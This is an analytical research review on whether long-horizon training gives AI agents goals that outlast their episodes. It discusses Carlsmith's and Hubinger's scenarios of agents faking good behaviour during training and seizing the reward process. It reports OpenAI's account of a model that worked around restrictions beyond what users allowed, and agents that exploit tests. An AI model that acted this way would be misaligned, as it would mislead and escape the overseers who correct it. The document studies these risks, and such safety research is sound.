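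A plan written in advance couldn't practically cover every course a long project might take. A project with 20 experiments, each with three possible results, could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways, so something has to choose the next move as results come in. But this doesn't have to be a model with a goal of its own. After each result, a developer could ask a model what to do next to achieve X. The whole system would keep returning to X, but the same model would pursue Y if the developer asked about Y instead. Soares's argument applies to the whole system, but it doesn't show that the model's weights make it favour X, or that the system would resist a change of goal.

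Soares also claims that the target doesn't have to be the one training was meant to produce. Humans evolved to want good food and friends, which helped their ancestors have descendants, but later invented birth control. If this is right, success at long tasks is evidence that a system pursues some target, but poor evidence of which one.

Some evidence links adaptability to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) compares agents' scores on short tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. This fits Soares's view, but more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so general ability could account for the correlation. Persistence also doesn't guarantee that a model remembers its assigned goal. OpenAI's *Safety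 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks kept trying where earlier ones had stopped, but that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs.

### Where an episode ends

The fourth claim depends on what counts as an episode. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period after an action during which training actively penalises a model for ignoring that action's consequences. If training lasts six months, an episode in this sense can last at most six months, because later results cannot affect the weights. It can be much shorter, and it can differ from what developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

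Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, we would expect the agent to take the 1. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method took it. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, gave up the 1 almost 90 per cent of the time, although the algorithm was set to ignore later days.

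Selecting whole agents by their results can have the same effect. Over 100 days, an agent that always gives collects 990, while one that always takes collects 100. A procedure that copies the agents with the highest totals will therefore favour giving, even if each agent's own learning algorithm optimises over only one day at a time. Because this selection rewards results across days, the true episode is longer than the nominal one, so the procedure would not produce a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense.

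### Whether a goal stops when the reward does

Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that beyond-episode goals will arise is that training doesn't directly reward them. Training also discourages them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, but spends them writing a public letter urging people to solve it within the next century. It gets a low score, and training makes such behaviour less likely. The same reasoning applies to a month-long episode, because rewards at the end of the month don't depend on anything that happens later.

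However, Carlsmith argues that goals may have no time limit by default. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal to learn, and it doesn't include "within five minutes". Similarly, an agent trained to collect gold coins might learn to value coins at any time.

An agent whose goal is limited to the current episode and one whose goal has no time limit earn different rewards only if training includes choices where the goals conflict. Suppose an agent can take ten coins now, or take one now and cause thirty more to appear after the episode. An agent that values all coins equally chooses the second option and loses nine coins' worth of reward, so training pushes against its goal. If no such choice comes up, training doesn't penalize the unlimited goal. Carlsmith suggests that developers could add these choices deliberately. This would work best before the model understands that it is in training.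 Once it does, a model with the unlimited goal might take the ten coins to avoid being changed.

How time is measured may also matter. A model might learn to finish its tasks within 100 clicks, the limit in training, but in use those clicks could be spread over weeks. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since a goal confined to the episode has to end at a particular point in calendar time. But some goals stay within the episode without involving a time limit. For example, a model might care that its answer is honest but not about what the answer leads to.

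Longer episodes could make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, even if training doesn't reward such goals. Carlsmith thinks a model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at predicting and weighing later consequences, so it would already be able to do much of the thinking that a still longer goal requires. He also suspects that such a model is more likely to ignore time limits entirely, but calls this intuition very hazy. He notes that a five-minute limit is not clearly simpler to represent than a one-month limit.

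A long memory is even weaker evidence of persistent goals, because an agent can remember far into the past without planning far ahead. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, for example, used information about 1,000 steps old to earn immediate rewards.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he said that developers might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". By default, he expects models to learn to seek a high score within that period. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and defines it as pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. Shah argues that an ambition such as taking over the world would need a much longer horizon. He thinks deception learned on short tasks could plausibly generalise to long ones, but he doesn't expect this by default.

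A goal with no end date could earn the same reward as one that ends after a week, which partly answers Shah. But Shah accepts that such a goal could survive training, and the argument doesn't show that we should expect one. His prediction also becomes less reassuring as episodes get longer. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking reward over a month would have reason to help seize control of the reward process if this paid off within the month, even if it had no goal beyond the episode.

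### Rival predictions about what training produces

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists reward-seeking as one of six kinds of goal that an imagined future system able to do the work of a research engineer might have. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that a given kind of goal would feature prominently in the system's behaviour. The estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent because the system may have several kinds of goal.

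| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written instructions for its training specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reward or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or that are widely useful, such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
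| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The argument for expecting reward-seeking is that any other goal will sometimes earn less reward, and training will then correct it. Kokotajlo objects that such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and that most people don't devote their lives to whatever reinforces their own behaviour. It is also unclear what a reward-seeking system would do when it plainly can't get any reward. This uncertainty matters for Shah's prediction because a deployed system may spend much of its time in such situations.

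The six possibilities concern what a system would pursue, and most don't specify for how long. Kokotajlo imagines a system that can work on its own for weeks, although only a tiny share of its training tasks last that long. Its ability would therefore have generalised to tasks longer than most of those it trained on, and its goals might or might not generalise in the same way.

All three forecasters gave a probability of at least 80 per cent that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might obey its written instructions when they clearly forbid something and otherwise seek reward. Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI system might pursue consistent goals only in situations like those in its training, and act unpredictably, though still competently, in very different ones. He compares this to two friends who seem to share the same values until a philosophy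 class presents them with strange thought experiments.

### How short-term training could produce longer goals

Developers may want a model to pursue results that come too late to be used in training. For example, waiting a year to see whether a model's decisions raised a company's profits would make training too slow. Developers could instead reward the model immediately for decisions that seem likely to raise that year's profits. This might teach it to pursue long-term profit, an intended beyond-episode goal. It might also teach the model to impress whoever judges its decisions. Carlsmith adds that the judges may be unable to tell whether the model is also learning to accept serious harm to others, because that harm would appear only later.

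A system can also act on long-term goals that its training didn't reward. Users can give a language-model agent a task lasting a year, even if its training episodes lasted minutes. Kokotajlo suggests that models may absorb goals from the text they first train on, including science fiction about powerful AI. Carlsmith also considers whether a model that starts with a mix of short-term habits and impulses might reflect on them and settle on a single long-term aim, as some people have done through moral philosophy. He doubts that the comparison with people tells us much about AI, because many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

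In another scenario, a beyond-episode goal survives because it leads the agent to behave well during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. The agent earns reward for reaching corner A, but its own target is corner B. Training can change its weights only after the first and second of its five episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its target to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that cares about all five episodes therefore reaches B more often if it behaves as its developers want until training ends.

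The agent has to know what training rewards, and it has to expect training to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a network that has adopted the rewarded objective as its own and one that has only learned what that objective is. The second kind of network treats the objective as a fact about the world, like the cue in the T-maze, and can use it to pursue something else. Memory can also matter, because if every episode looks the same and the agent's internal state resets each time, the agent cannot tell which episode it is in. It would need a record that survives the reset, or some visible sign that training is over.

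It is less clear how training would produce an agent that cares about later episodes. Hubinger and colleagues consider this most plausible when the agent needs such a goal to perform well, such as when actions have permanent effects across episodes. Carlsmith also considers whether training might extend a short-term goal because the longer-term one leads the agent to behave better. He doubts this mainly because gradient descent makes small changes, each of which normally has to increase reward.

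The grid shows why this could be an obstacle. Suppose the agent values each episode at a fraction β of the one before. Going to B immediately is worth 1 to it, while waiting until the third episode is worth

$$\beta^2 + \beta^3 + \beta^4$$

This is greater than 1 only if β is above about 0.68. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 would not change the agent's behaviour or earn it extra reward, so training would not push β higher. A real network may also not store its goal separately, in which case training would have to change many of its habits at once.

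Carlsmith does not rule out this route, because networks have so many weights that a gradual path may exist where nobody expects one. Training might also start from a long-term drive that arose for other reasons and already partly influences the model's behaviour. If that drive led the model to seek reward more effectively, training could gradually strengthen it.

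## Experiments on how persistently trained agents pursue goals

If pressing a button always lights a lamp, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to press the button or to light the lamp. Researchers can measure how often two such goals have to conflict in training before agents learn the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and their colleagues introduced the term in two papers in 2022. Langosco's group trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always near the same corner, and the mouse still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

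### How often two goals have to conflict

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games. They varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy (a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour) from 0.001 to 10 per cent. The last column gives the rough share at which agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal.

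| Intended goal | Proxy | Levels that separate them | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | Ten keys and three chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On levels that separated the goals, they scored badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, which showed that they had kept their skills. In the third game, ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, so nearly every key was worth collecting. Agents trained mostly on these levels kept collecting keys even when there were too few chests to use them on.

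A short proof shows why training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour on only a share α of levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels. Its average loss is therefore at most α. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible return, this agent meets that standard whenever α is no larger than ε. With a share of 0.1 per cent, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001. The proof shows only that misgeneralisation is possible.

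Longer training reduces ε without changing α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. When 0.1 per cent of mazes separated the goals, agents gradually stopped going for the dish, but at lower shares the extra training had little effect. If each training round consists of 128 steps in each of 256 new mazes, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 0.001 per cent, only about 16 of those separate the goals. Training for 1,500 million steps raises that number to about 117, but the share stays the same.

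Repeatedly training agents on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score worked better than training them for longer. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly on the levels that separate the goals, so it gets more practice on them. In the corner game, every version of this method produced agents that pursued the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the available levels separated the goals. The method is less reliable when the best possible score is hard to estimate. In the game with keys, one version that estimated it from the agents' own best attempts did worse than sampling levels at random.

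The agents' observations also affected which goal they learned. In the dish game, the observations repeated the dish's position six times but gave the cheese's position only once. When each position appeared once, agents were much less likely to learn the wrong goal, even at low shares.

All these agents saw the whole maze and had no recurrent memory. An agent therefore doesn't need hidden information or memory to pursue the wrong target skilfully.

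### Persistence learned from longer examples

An agent also has to learn when to keep trying and when to stop. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, using language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. They used imitation, with no reward, to train an eight-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 runs by a stronger model. The smaller model learned from only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of the stronger model's output in each run. These lengths measure how much of each example the agent learned from, not the length of its own episodes or the reach of a discount factor.

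The researchers then gave each agent eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. Successful attempts rose from 78 at the shortest length to 97 and 111, then levelled off at 110. The table shows successes out of eight on four tasks, with the average number of rounds per run in brackets. In each round, the agent acts and receives the computer's output.

| Tokens used per example | crack-7z-hash | modernize-fortran-build | simple-web-scraper | vim-terminal-task |
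|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 2 (10.5) | 2 (6.9) | 4 (28.3) |
| 8,192 | 0 | 3 (15.5) | 8 (7.4) | 5 (13.0) |
| 12,288 | 4 (27.1) | 3 (11.6) | 3 (7.3) | 1 (18.8) |
| 16,384 | 5 (32.6) | 7 (12.9) | 5 (9.3) | 3 (23.1) |

In the Fortran task, the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so the improvement at the longest setting reflects better recovery from errors. In the web-scraper task, the agent with the shortest examples never recovered after seeing the main bug. It sometimes dismissed the problem as acceptable or edited the wrong file. In some failed runs, the agent with the longest examples had already written a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw.

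Dang and colleagues describe a shift from too little persistence to too much, but the individual tasks fit this description only loosely. The shortest examples produced the longest runs on the vim task, and the web-scraper score was lower at 12,288 tokens than at 16,384. The researchers treat differences of one or two successes out of eight as noise. The averages support the description better. Between the last two settings, the average length of successful runs rose from 10.8 rounds to 12.7, while the number of successes did not increase.

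The longer settings also gave the agents more material to learn from, and training time rose from 10 hours to 51. The order of training mattered too. An agent trained first on 8,192 tokens, and then on all the runs that continued past that point, up to 16,384 tokens, succeeded 123 times instead of 110. Using only the half of the longer runs that the first-stage agent found most predictable gave 122 successes and also shortened some runs. On the task fix-pandas-version, which agents solved every time with either method, the average fell from 17.5 rounds to 9.9. An agent can therefore learn from long examples to recover from errors without carrying on needlessly.

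### A model trained to work for long periods

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model describes persistence that went beyond what users had allowed. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around technical restrictions to finish its task. In some cases each action looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

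OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, and gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

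According to OpenAI, the memory training helped the model stay aligned through longer runs. This suggests that in some runs the model had kept pursuing the task after losing track of the conditions attached to it. Such a failure doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, because the user assigned the task.

The account can't show that training on long tasks caused the behaviour, because OpenAI did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on short tasks. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, it will take at least one in about 1 per cent of 10-step runs and 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs, although its tendencies are the same in both. OpenAI also changed several things before restoring access, so the outcome doesn't show how much each change contributed.

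*SpecBench* (2026) varies task length more systematically, but only at test time. It measures how much worse agents' programs do on held-out tests than on the tests used for validation, which can reveal programs that pass tests without meeting the full specification. This gap grew with the length of the program the task required. Larger tasks were thus associated with more exploitation of tests, but the experiment leaves open whether training on larger tasks would make agents more inclined to exploit them.

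### Goal drift in long contexts

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in a prompt, so researchers can test how long the agents keep following those goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, they instructed the models either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the agents' purchases showed which goal they were following. The agents also received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no direct orders to change.

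The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that an agent invested according to its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a drift score of 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

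In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, with temporary phases of up to 64 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling holdings that no longer suited their goal than at buying the right new ones.

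Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original instruction was far back in their context. They replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and actions with random text. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a record of past actions can make it harder for an agent to return to its goal.

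Models released in 2025 did better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer models they tested. They then had these models take over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some other models recognised the right goal but did not pursue it effectively.

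In another test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions but left the record of its earlier decisions in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to lowering emissions, and the version of Claude that reasons before acting also did well.

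A tendency to repeat past behaviour could explain the failures in both tests, which look like weak commitment to a goal after a handover and stubbornness after a change of instructions. The same tendency could also produce a perfect score in the original 30-quarter test, because an agent that starts correctly only has to repeat its first decisions. A low drift score is therefore weak evidence of a persistent goal unless the test also requires the agent to change its actions.

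The results also depend on the task. When agents ordered a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from a predecessor's drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests coding agents with a constraint in their system prompt and finds that they abandon some constraints much more readily than others. It identifies the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. There is still no standard measure for comparing such studies. In August 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) described the proposed measures of goal drift and goal persistence as early and non-standardised.

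All these goals came from prompts, so the tests tell us little about goals that training has stored in a model's weights.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as

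$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here R is the model's average return, R₀ is the return from random choices, and R_c is the return the model could get by fully using its abilities. R_c is estimated from how well the model does on each part of the task separately.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. If random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model measures well enough to build one of 17 but builds one of 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

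Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, although no task had more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores were consistent with other measures, such as whether a model would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell. But these tasks usually took no more than about 100 steps, so they don't show how the models would behave over days of work.

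A model can also pursue an object that no longer helps it reach its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and succeeded. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

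This behavior resembles that of the maze agents that collected too many keys, but the cause may be different. Those agents had earned reward in levels where keys were scarce, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was given an explanation of keys and doors in its prompt. Its bias toward the key could come from that explanation or from associations it learned from text.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to read a rough map and several planned moves from the model's internal activity, much as others had done with Sokoban agents. They let the model see the whole grid so that poor memory or exploration could not be mistaken for a weak goal. They had found that even leading language models did badly in grids with hidden areas, often retracing their steps for no reason. Showing the whole grid makes the results easier to interpret but removes the features of the environment that make memory useful.

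### Gains beyond the training horizon

Nobody seems to have varied hidden information, threat or episode length in training and then measured whether an agent's goals outlast the episode. The closest experiments vary the optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead the training process takes results into account. In a small grid world, *MONA* (2025) finds that a longer horizon makes the agent more likely to earn reward in an unintended way, although all of that reward comes within the episode.

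Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, looked for behaviour that has a benefit only later. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. Learners given ordinary training, which corrected only the current error, did not exploit this.

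Many learners did exploit it when the researchers trained them in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment prevented this, because they no longer stayed long enough to benefit from their own earlier guesses. The same method did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

The selection process rewarded the later gains, so this was not a beyond-episode goal in the sense used in *Scheming AIs*. The experiment also varied the training procedure while keeping the environment the same. But it shows that a test for longer-term goals has to check for hidden rewards across episodes.

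### The smallest experiment that could fill the gap

A minimal experiment could use two groups of recurrent agents trained in environments that differ in one feature. Suppose each agent tends a small garden for 100 steps per episode. It can eat a seed for a reward of 1, or plant it and later eat the fruit for a reward of 3. Some seeds are dead and never grow. Labels show which seeds are alive and how long they take to ripen, and a clock shows how much of the episode is left.

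The labels stay visible for one group of agents but appear only at the start for the other, which has to remember them. In training, every live seed can ripen before the episode ends, so an agent that values fruit at any time earns the same reward as one that values only the current episode's fruit.

Each garden has a sign showing whether it will survive the reset or be cleared. The surviving gardens sometimes contain fruit at the start of an episode, which lets the agents learn what the signs mean. As in Krueger and colleagues' remedy, the agents move between gardens, so no agent is ever rewarded for fruit it planted in an earlier episode.

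The researchers then freeze the agents' weights and make the labels visible to both groups. They offer each agent a live seed that will ripen 20 steps after the episode ends. An agent that pursues only reward within the episode should eat the seed. One that has learned a habit of planting live seeds will plant it in either kind of garden. An agent with a goal that extends beyond the episode should plant it more often in a garden that survives than in one that will be cleared. The researchers compare the difference between these two planting rates across the groups.

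A difference of zero could also mean that the agents don't understand what happens after a reset. A third group, rewarded in training for fruit that ripens after the reset, would show whether the test can detect a longer-term goal. The first two groups should reach the same level of skill before the test, since agents that have to remember labels may learn more slowly. Swapping internal states between episodes with different labels would show whether those agents use their memory.

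Ten training runs per group might be enough for a first result. If the difference in planting rates has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the comparison between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.09, so the experiment could detect an effect of roughly 0.2 or more.

The same design could test the other features separately. To study episode length, researchers could compare episodes of 100 and 1,000 steps with the same ripening times. To study threat, they could add a predator that ends the episode when it catches the agent. They would have to keep the predator out of the final test, because an agent that expects to be caught has a reason to eat its seeds immediately, whatever its longer-term goals.
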